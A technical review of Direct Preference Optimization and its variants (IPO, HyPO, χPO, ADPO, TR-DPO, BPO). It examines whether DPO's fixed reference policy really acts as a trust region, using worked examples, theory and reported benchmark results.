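DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, without sampling from the policy, and its loss contains a fixed reference policy. In the problem DPO was derived from, this reference keeps the ideal solution close to the model's starting point. It does not guarantee the same for the trained model, though papers often say it does, because the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses in each pair. A policy can therefore lower the loss while moving probability to responses that nobody compared.

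### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the best policy for RLHF's KL-regularised objective, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel:

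$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta h,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $h$ is the margin. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trained policy and applying the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair, $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. Training therefore fits a reward model whose score, called the implicit reward, is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The policy is by construction the best response to that reward.

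The gradient raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions.

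### Three premises behind the claim

The original DPO paper says that DPO implicitly optimises the same objective as RLHF, and later papers repeat this in stronger terms. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that the reference model implicitly builds in the KL constraint. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) says that DPO incorporates KL regularisation of strength $\beta$, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) says that $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is anchored to the reference.

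The fixed reference in DPO acts as a trust region only if the ideal optimum is KL-regularised, training approaches that optimum, and the loss penalises distance from the reference during training.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even if preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite reward fits the preferences best. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, pointed out that this equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every possible response. Supervised training can at best make it accurate on average for responses like those in the data.

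### What the loss measures

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 0.10 each, and $\beta=0.1$. The margin starts at zero and the loss at 0.693. Training then halves the preferred response's probability to 0.05 and cuts the rejected response's to 0.005. The margin becomes $\log 0.5-\log 0.05=2.303$, and the loss falls to 0.585. The loss falls even though the preferred response has become less likely and 0.145 of the probability has moved to responses outside the pair.

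Any policy that makes the preferred response ten times as likely as the rejected one has the same loss:

| Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Loss | KL(trained ‖ reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80, as in the reference | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.802, in the reference's proportions | 0.585 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945, in the reference's proportions | 0.585 | 0.11 |
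| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.9989, in the reference's proportions | 0.585 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.80 unchanged, plus 0.145 on a one-in-a-million response | 0.585 | 1.67 |

RLHF's explicit penalty would charge the last policy about 20 times as much as the second. DPO's loss gives no reason to prefer either.

The loss therefore does not penalise distance from the reference. For a pair that judges compared once, the loss falls whenever the margin grows, so its gradient pushes the policy away from the reference from the start and never reverses. *SP^2DPO* also says that $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss pushes the policy away from the reference to satisfy preferences, which is closer to what happens.

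The reference still has some restraining effect. The gradient weakens as $\beta h$ grows, and by $\beta h=5$ the factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. With $\beta=1$, this happens once the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one reach about 150 times their starting value, but with $\beta=0.1$ the odds must grow by a factor of $e^{50}$. A larger $\beta$ therefore slows training sooner, which limits movement in a run of fixed length. Disagreement between judges also limits the margin. If 80 per cent of them prefer one response, the average loss is lowest at $\beta h=\log 4$. But with $\beta=0.1$, that multiplies the odds by $4^{10}$, or about a million.

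### When preferred responses become less likely

Several groups have seen DPO lower the probabilities of both responses in real training, as it does in the example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is common. Engineers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO starts, so those responses resemble samples from the reference. Their average log-ratio then approximates $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which starts at zero and becomes negative if the policy moves at all, so the preferred responses become less likely on average.

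The fall is not necessarily harmful. In the same experiments, output quality first improved as these probabilities fell, then declined. Song and colleagues show how the fall can help when the best response is missing from the data. Suppose three responses differ along one scale, such as politeness, and the model can only tilt its probabilities along that scale. The reference gives each response a probability of one third. If judges compare only the middle and worst responses and prefer the middle one, a tilt that produces a margin of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67 for the best response, 0.24 for the middle and 0.09 for the worst. The policy improves even though both compared responses lose probability, because that probability moves to the best response.

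The same mechanism can raise the probability of bad responses when the model generalises wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with three choices at each step and a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC (another direct method) all gave substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. When training lowers the probability of responses in the data, the loss doesn't specify which other responses should gain it, so this depends on how the network generalises.

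### Near-certain preferences and IPO's reply

Even on the pairs it does measure, DPO may set no finite limit on how far the policy moves from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair of responses where judges always prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this preference only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives the second response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

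Small datasets often make preferences look certain. If 80 per cent of people prefer one response and three of them label the pair, all three choose that response about half the time. If each pair has only one label, as is usual, every preference looks certain. This is less of a problem with a separate reward model, because regularisation and incomplete training keep its scores finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

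Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead of an unbounded reward, minus the same KL penalty. For a pair with one label, its loss is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, IPO's target margin is 5, and the gradient reverses if the margin exceeds it. If preferences are certain and the reference gives two responses equal probability, IPO's optimal policy produces the better one with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. This is 0.993 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.622 at $\beta=1$ and 0.512 at $\beta=10$, while DPO's is 1 at every $\beta$. In a test with three responses, each pair was compared once, and the results gave a consistent ranking. DPO converged to always producing the top response at every regularisation strength, while IPO kept the policy spread across the responses when regularisation was strong.

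*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO's fixed target sets the same margin whether one response is slightly or vastly better, so it pushes too hard on close pairs and too little on clear ones. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), however, says that IPO avoids DPO's over-optimisation because it is bounded, and builds one of its training methods on IPO.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, though, that IPO limits the margin, not the policy's distance from the reference. Every policy in the table with a DPO loss of 0.585 has an IPO loss of 7.3, down from 25 at the reference. The proof that IPO has a unique best policy assumes that the data cover every response the reference can produce. An appendix to the IPO paper shows that if there are three possible responses and judges only ever compare two, infinitely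 many policies minimise the loss, including ones that almost always produce the third.

### Over-optimisation in direct methods

In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether these weaknesses affect language models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts using DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

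For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence from the reference and then fell. Runs with small $\beta$ moved furthest from the reference, did best after only a quarter of the data, and then worsened as their divergence kept growing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had fitted a curve to reinforcement learning against a reward model. The same curve fitted these results well, although these methods use no separate reward model. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward predicted which models wrote better summaries, so engineers could not have used them to detect the decline.

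The results also contain the best evidence that the reference restrains DPO. The final divergence clearly depended on $\beta$ for every method, so $\beta$ works as a rough control. IPO generally ended at lower divergence than DPO for the same $\beta$ and was less prone to decline. With the largest model, it showed little or no over-optimisation. A bounded margin therefore seems to help in practice, even though it does not bound the distance.

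### Coverage: what online sampling adds

Whether DPO approaches the KL-regularised optimum depends on coverage, the extent to which the data include the responses that a trained policy might produce. Song and colleagues proved that DPO and IPO need global coverage, which means that no policy that training could reach makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference does. Online RLHF needs this bound to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

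Their counterexample for DPO has three possible responses, of which the reference produces only two. Suppose the rewards DPO learns for these two are both only 0.01 too low. With $\beta=0.1$, each response receives $e^{-0.1}=0.905$ times its correct probability. The remaining 9.5 per cent must go to the third response, which the reference never produces, so this small error makes the KL divergence infinite, although the objective from which DPO was derived penalises that divergence.

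Online RLHF avoids this because it samples from the current policy and applies the penalty to those samples. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. This limit is weak (20 for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$), but DPO has no equivalent.

A real language model gives every token some probability, so its coverage constant and the divergence are both finite, but the constant can still be enormous. If a reference gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.1, a policy that always writes this response makes it $10^{100}$ times as likely as the reference does. A bound that multiplies DPO's error by such a number is too loose to be useful.

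Song and colleagues then added the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and uses these only to estimate and penalise KL divergence from the reference. The new responses need no labels. On the Reddit summarisation task:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL(trained ‖ reference) |
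|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's higher win rates are more informative than its lower divergence, which an added penalty would produce in almost any method. They suggest that much of DPO's extra movement was not improving the summaries. HyPO's win rate was still lower than published results for PPO. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, DPO lowered the average score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

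### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Online sampling enforces a KL penalty, but a KL penalty may itself be too weak. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the chi-squared divergence is a better measure of how far a learned reward can be trusted:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

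They proved that if a reward model has a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference's own responses, its average error on another policy's responses is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+D_{\chi^2}}$. This is the closest counterpart in preference training to TRPO's bound on its surrogate, because it limits how much less reliable an estimate made at one policy becomes as another policy moves away. KL divergence is a poor substitute for chi-squared divergence here. The last policy in the earlier table has a KL divergence of only 1.67 but a chi-squared divergence of about 10,500, so the reward error on its responses could be 100 times as large as on the reference's.

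χPO replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in the DPO loss with $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and clips the difference in this quantity between the two responses. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under χPO's regularisation can make a response at most $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as the reference does, up to a constant factor. Under KL regularisation, the corresponding limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are 11 and about 22,026, ignoring the constant factor.

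A small example from the paper shows what the difference can do. The reference produces a safe response worth 0.5 half the time. It produces each of two rare responses 5 per cent of the time, one worth 1 and the other 0, and otherwise gives worthless responses. If the comparisons happen to include neither rare response, the data cannot show which one is good. Suppose training guesses wrongly. With $\beta=0.1$, the policies are:

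| Policy | Safe response | Bad rare response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

DPO makes every response in the data less likely and produces a policy far worse than the reference. This policy is the exact KL-regularised optimum for the mistaken reward, so it is also the target of RLHF with the same reward model and $\beta$. Reaching the optimum therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy stays where its reward estimates are reliable.

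In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit task, the win rates were:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much less sensitive to long training and small $\beta$. But the same $\beta$ represents a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, and at each method's best setting the difference is within the margin of error. The experiment supports χPO as a safeguard against bad settings more than as a way to train a better model.

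χPO also does not remove the dependence on sampled pairs. When the preferred response falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.005, its loss improves too, from 0.693 to 0.565. The theoretical guarantee requires an additional assumption that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range for every response the model could produce, including those outside the data.

### ADPO's implicit trust region

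Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, makes an explicit claim to a trust region. Anchored Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO) takes a group of candidate responses and divides each one's log-ratio to an anchor policy by a temperature $\tau$. It turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1 within the group, then trains these to match a target distribution $q$, which might come from rankings, rewards or a teacher model. If the match is exact, the trained policy satisfies

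$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(y\mid x)^{\tau}.$$

Near this solution, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it, and more steeply when $\tau$ is small. Wang calls this bowl-shaped region an implicit trust region and compares it with TRPO's, but states that it is centred on the target, not the anchor. Most smooth losses with a single minimum have a similar region. TRPO's trust region keeps the policy close to the old policy, under which the estimates guiding the update were made, whereas ADPO's loss pulls the policy toward its target even if the target is wrong.

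The loss also does not change if the log-ratios of all candidates in a group rise or fall by the same amount. Wang presents this as an advantage because it removes biases that affect a whole group equally. The same invariance lets all the candidates lose probability to responses outside the group without increasing the loss, as in DPO.

The paper also misdescribes DPO. DPO's loss has contained a reference policy from the start, but the paper describes standard DPO as the special case with a uniform reference, and the version with a non-uniform reference as a more stable "anchored DPO". For two responses and a definite label, ADPO's loss with a non-uniform anchor is exactly the DPO loss with $\beta=1/\tau$. ADPO adds support for longer lists and uncertain labels. Uncertain labels give the margin a finite target, for the same reason that disagreement between judges does.

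Wang reports that ADPO beat standard DPO by 12 to 93 per cent in 12 noisy settings. If that baseline followed the paper's definition, it had no reference policy, so the gains do not show an improvement over DPO as others use it. Updating the anchor during training improved results by 5 to 11 per cent in three of four noisy online settings, while a fixed anchor worked best for copying a teacher policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. These small tests provide little evidence about whether the method would keep a large language model near its anchor.

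### How DPO differs from TRPO

TRPO keeps each new policy within a set radius of the previous one, so the region moves as the policy is updated. DPO's reference stays at the supervised model for the whole run, and DPO sets no maximum distance from it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large a change in log-ratio corresponds to a given difference in reward, but it does not rule out any policy.

The old policy does not appear in DPO's loss. On the first update, the old policy is the same as the reference, and it is also the behaviour policy if the supervised model wrote the responses. By the thousandth update it may be far from both, but the gradient still comes from the same pairs and reference probabilities. Only the learning rate and other optimiser settings, such as gradient clipping, limit the step from one policy to the next. TR-DPO and BPO replace DPO's fixed reference with one that changes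 during training.

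## Letting the reference move: TR-DPO and BPO

Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) and BPO keep DPO's loss but change its reference policy during training. TR-DPO learns from a fixed dataset and regularly moves the reference toward the current policy. BPO collects new responses during training and uses the policy that generated them as the reference. In both methods the reference follows the policy, as it does in TRPO. But neither method adds a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference, and a reference that follows the policy too closely stops restraining it.

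### How TR-DPO updates the reference

Gorbatovski and colleagues, who published TR-DPO at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, tried two update rules. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every $\tau$ training steps. A soft update averages the two sets of weights after every step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

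With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\alpha=1$ the reference is always a copy of the current policy. The same rules give TR-IPO when applied to IPO, and TR-KTO when applied to Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a loss that treats good and bad responses separately instead of in pairs. Moving the reference lengthened training by about 3 to 7 per cent.

### The curvature argument

The case for resetting the reference starts from the way DPO's gradient fades. As a function of the margin $h$, the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ has slope $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ and curvature $\beta^2\sigma(\beta h)\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. Leaving out the powers of $\beta$, the two factors are:

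| Scaled margin $\beta h$ | Gradient factor | Curvature factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When a hard update copies the policy into the reference, every margin returns to zero. For a pair whose scaled margin was 3, the curvature factor rises from 0.045 to 0.25 and the gradient factor from 0.047 to 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that on the flat part of the loss, a policy that has begun to lower the probability of both responses has difficulty raising them again. If so, resetting the reference would give it a chance to recover.

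The numbers are correct, but they do not establish the hypothesis. A reset makes the gradient stronger without changing its direction, which still depends only on the difference between the two responses' log probabilities. A stronger gradient could equally speed up the fall. The argument also fits IPO poorly, because IPO's squared loss has the same curvature in the margin everywhere, so a reset has no lost curvature to restore. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that this part of IPO's curvature does not necessarily shrink, but argue that the total does. Even so, TR-IPO produced some of their largest gains.

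Resets changed the outcome on the toy problem where DPO had moved probability to sequences outside the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the same kind of recurrent network for 200 passes over a single preference pair, using 100 random seeds. DPO and IPO again raised the probability of sequences outside the pair. With $\tau=8$ or $\alpha=0.6$, TR-DPO and TR-IPO lowered that probability and made the preferred sequence more likely. KTO did not have the problem even with a fixed reference. The experiment supports resetting the reference, but it does not test whether curvature is why resets help.

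### Results with Pythia

The first language-model tests used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The tasks were Reddit summarisation and Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each TR-DPO model with its DPO counterpart on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts each method won, and the rest were ties.

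| Model | Update | Dialogue: TR-DPO vs DPO | Summaries: TR-DPO vs DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | Soft, $\alpha=0.6$ | 42.4 vs 32.4 | 46.4 vs 41.8 |
| 2.8B | Hard, $\tau=512$ | 39.8 vs 36.8 | 47.4 vs 42.0 |
| 6.9B | Soft, $\alpha=0.6$ | 35.0 vs 40.6 | 40.0 vs 47.8 |
| 6.9B | Hard, $\tau=512$ | 39.6 vs 37.4 | 49.4 vs 41.0 |
| 12B | Soft, $\alpha=0.6$ | 40.0 vs 36.0 | 43.8 vs 45.0 |
| 12B | Hard, $\tau=512$ | 39.4 vs 34.2 | 42.0 vs 45.6 |

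TR-DPO with soft updates did worse than DPO on both tasks at 6.9 billion parameters, and with either kind of update it did worse on summaries at 12 billion. Hard updates did better with the IPO and KTO loss functions. On summaries, TR-IPO beat IPO by 52.5 to 38.2 per cent at 6.9 billion parameters, and TR-KTO beat KTO by 50.8 to 34.2 per cent at 12 billion.

Gorbatovski and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.6$ and $\tau=512$ after trying a range of values on the smallest model. For summaries, these two settings had p-values of 0.0488 and 0.0491, the only two of twelve below 0.05. This is weak evidence because the p-values were not corrected for the number of settings tried. The dialogue result for soft updates is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.0007. For hard updates on dialogue, the paper reports both 39.8 to 36.8 per cent, as in the table, and 41.8 to 34.2 per cent for the same model and settings.

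With batches of 128 and one pass over the data, training takes about 1,256 steps on dialogue and 573 on summaries, so updating the reference every 512 steps moves it only twice on dialogue and once on summaries. On summaries, a hard-update run is therefore the same as a fixed-reference run until the last 61 steps, when the learning rate is already low. Those steps seem unlikely to produce a 14-point lead for TR-IPO, and ordinary variation between runs may account for part of it.

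### Results with Llama 3

The second set of tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and about 61,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. In the "base" setup, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model on conversations and then trained it on the dataset's own response pairs. In the "instruct" setup, they started from Meta's instruction-tuned model, which generated eight responses to each prompt, and a ranking model selected the best and worst. Soft updates used $\alpha=0.8$, and hard updates used $\tau=32$, which gives about 14 updates per run. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

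| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| TR-IPO, soft | 29.5 | 19.4 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| TR-IPO, hard | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
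| TR-KTO, soft | 14.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| TR-KTO, hard | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 |

The rise from 18.2 to 27.7 per cent for the base model is large compared with the standard error of 0.8. On Arena-Hard, the base model's 95 per cent confidence intervals for DPO and both versions of TR-DPO do not overlap. The instruct model's intervals do overlap, and hard updates scored slightly below DPO. On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning tests, the base model averaged between 71.1 and 71.3 with all three methods, so the gains on AlpacaEval did not extend to those tasks.

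Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced the setup of an earlier paper and used its scores for DPO, IPO and KTO instead of retraining these baselines. Small differences in training or evaluation may therefore contribute to the gaps.

The best update frequency differed sharply between the two sets of tests. On the Llama base model, TR-DPO's score rose from 20.3 per cent when the reference was updated every 256 steps to 27.7 per cent when it was updated every 32. On the smallest Pythia model, TR-DPO lost to DPO on dialogue by 29.6 to 51.0 per cent when it updated every 64 steps. Training became unstable with $\alpha=0.9$ or with updates more frequent than every 16 steps. An engineer would therefore have to tune the update rule for each model and dataset.

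### Do resets only lower beta?

Resetting the reference lets the policy move further, and so does lowering $\beta$. With IPO, the two can be equivalent. If the labels for a pair always agree, training to completion gives a margin of $1/(2\beta)$ over the current reference. A reset makes that policy the new reference, and the next stage adds another $1/(2\beta)$. After $k$ completed stages, the margin over the original model is

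$$\frac{k}{2\beta}=\frac{1}{2(\beta/k)},$$

which is the target of a single run with $\beta/k$. At $\beta=0.01$, the value in the Pythia tests, one stage has a target of 50 and three stages reach 150. This is the same accumulation as with repeated old-policy steps, and $\beta$ now does the work of $\lambda$, since the reference is an old policy.

In practice, stages end long before completion. In the Llama runs, the policy saw 4,096 pairs once each between hard updates. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether such early resets have any effect beyond that of a lower $\beta$. They trained the smallest Pythia model on dialogue at several values of $\beta$, with both a fixed and a moving reference. GPT-4 rated the responses to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

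TR-DPO and DPO scored about the same at small KL divergences from the supervised model. At larger divergences, DPO's quality declined earlier, while TR-DPO kept improving and reached a higher peak. TR-DPO with $\beta=0.03$ and DPO with $\beta=0.01$ ended at the same divergence, but TR-DPO's responses were better. TR-DPO also gave higher probabilities to both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data, which suggests that less probability had moved to other responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that lowering DPO's $\beta$ is not enough to match a moving reference.

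This is the best evidence that resets do more than weaken the anchor. It is consistent with the IPO calculation, which assumes that every stage reaches its optimum. When training stops early, two routes to the same KL divergence can produce different policies. But the test covered only one small model and one automatic judge, and TR-DPO began to repeat words with $\beta=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.6$.

The name "trust region" fits TR-DPO only loosely. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose it because each stage optimises around the latest reference. But they intended the updates to relax the constraint that keeps the policy near the supervised model, and their best scores came at larger distances from that model. Within a stage, DPO's loss sets no maximum distance from the reference, and each reset removes the slowing effect of a large margin. TRPO re-estimates advantages under each new policy, but TR-DPO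 keeps the same preference pairs throughout, so its reference moves to policies that generated none of the training responses.

### BPO: the behaviour policy as reference

BPO collects the new data that TR-DPO lacks. Xu and colleagues argue that when a policy learns from responses that an intermediate version wrote, that version should be the reference. A run of $T$ training steps has $F$ labelling phases, and each phase works as follows:

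1. The algorithm copies the current policy. The copy serves as both the behaviour policy and the reference.
2. The copy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts, and a judge labels the better one.
3. The policy trains on these pairs for $T/F$ steps with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss, measuring its margins from the copy.

When $F=1$ and training starts from the supervised model, this is ordinary offline training. When $F=T$, the copy and the data are refreshed at every step.

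Xu and colleagues tested BPO on Gemma with 2 billion parameters, using 10,000 prompts for each task and the same total number of labelled pairs for every method. The table gives the percentage of Reddit summaries that beat a human-written one, averaged over three runs:

| Loss | Offline, fixed reference | On-policy, fixed reference | On-policy, BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 |
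| IPO | 68.5 | 83.7 | 88.6 |
| SLiC | 74.0 | 82.6 | 90.1 |

The last two columns both use fresh data at every step, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reference. For DPO, the difference is 12.3 points. It is smaller on the other tasks: 90.6 against 93.5 per cent for helpfulness, and 96.9 against 97.7 per cent for harmlessness.

Labelling at every step would be impractical with human judges, so Xu and colleagues also tried training in two phases, with a single added round of labelling halfway through. Two-phase BPO scored 80.2 per cent on summaries and 89.1 on helpfulness, compared with 72.0 and 82.2 for offline DPO. The two methods differ in both data and reference, and the experiment did not include two-phase training with a fixed reference. On summaries, however, two-phase BPO also outscored DPO with fresh labels at every step, which reached 77.2, so the reference probably contributed.

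Having a better reference model than the supervised one does not explain BPO's gain. Xu and colleagues tested this by training a model with BPO until its summaries won 91.5 per cent of comparisons, then using it as the fixed reference for a new on-policy DPO run. That run still did clearly worse than BPO. They attribute the gain to keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy, but on-policy BPO has no term that does this.

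### A reference with no pull

When the algorithm refreshes the reference before every gradient step, the policy and the reference are identical at the moment it computes the gradient. The margin is zero for every pair, and the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(0)\,\nabla h=-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The reference no longer affects the step, and $\beta$ only scales it. An explicit KL penalty and PPO's clipping likewise have no effect on the first step away from their anchor.

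At zero margin, the gradients of the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses point in the same direction and differ only in scale. That may explain why the three BPO versions finished within 1.5 points of one another on summaries, while the on-policy runs with a fixed reference differed by 6.5 points.

This leaves a standard policy gradient. Averaged over response pairs sampled from the current policy, the step is proportional to the gradient of the probability that the policy's response is preferred to one from a frozen copy of itself. This is compatible with TRPO's reasoning because the compared responses come from the policy at the start of the step. TRPO also limits the length of the step, but here only the optimiser's settings do.

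Xu and colleagues trained on-policy BPO with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights that change while the original model stays frozen. With one adapter, the simplest setup, training was unstable and performance deteriorated early. Training five adapters and averaging their weights for generation prevented this, and the results in the table come from that version. The lack of an anchor could explain the deterioration, since nothing pulled the policy back after a bad step. If the averaged model served as the reference, using five adapters would also restore some restraint, because each adapter would differ from the average and so have a nonzero margin.

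The lack of restraint also affects how to interpret BPO's scores, because the same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. A policy without a fixed reference can adapt to that reward model faster than one whose gradients shrink as it moves away from its reference, and this would raise its win rate whether or not people would prefer its responses. The test with a stronger reference does not rule out this explanation, because that reference was also fixed, but evaluation by an independent judge could have tested it.

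BPO comes closer to a trust region when each phase lasts many steps. As in TRPO, the policy at the start of the phase both generates the responses and serves as the reference in the loss. The gradient on a preference pair weakens as the current policy increases its margin on that pair relative to the reference. But the loss still does not bound how far the policy moves during a phase.

### Averaging instead of copying

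An averaged reference trails behind the policy, but it may trail too closely to have much pull. If the policy's weights move at a steady rate, a soft update keeps the reference $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps behind. This lag varies widely across the settings in these papers. It is 199 steps at $\alpha=0.005$ but only a quarter of a step at $\alpha=0.8$, TR-DPO's value for Llama, which makes the margins almost as small as in on-policy BPO.

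Soft and hard updates with similar delays can produce different results. The reference trails the policy by about 9 steps with a soft update at $\alpha=0.1$, and by 7.5 steps on average with a hard update every 16 steps. On the Llama base model, TR-DPO scored 17.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with the soft update and 26.4 per cent with the hard one.

Xu and colleagues tried to prevent BPO's collapse with one adapter by using an averaged reference. At averaging rates from 0.0001 to 0.05, performance always deteriorated within about 40 steps. Rates of 0.00001 and below gave almost the same results as a fixed reference. The failure at 0.0001 is puzzling, because after 40 steps the reference would have moved at most 0.4 per cent of the way to the policy. So small a change can hardly have weakened the reference's constraint on the policy, so the collapse probably had another cause as well, perhaps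 the single adapter itself.

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) had no such trouble in *TUR-DPO* with a rate of 0.005, which is within the range that failed in BPO. Their method adds a reward for well-structured reasoning to DPO's margin and gives less weight to pairs whose reasoning is hard to assess. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using an averaged reference instead of a fixed one raised accuracy from 62.4 to 62.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 44.7 to 45.1 per cent on general questions. The models' confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better.

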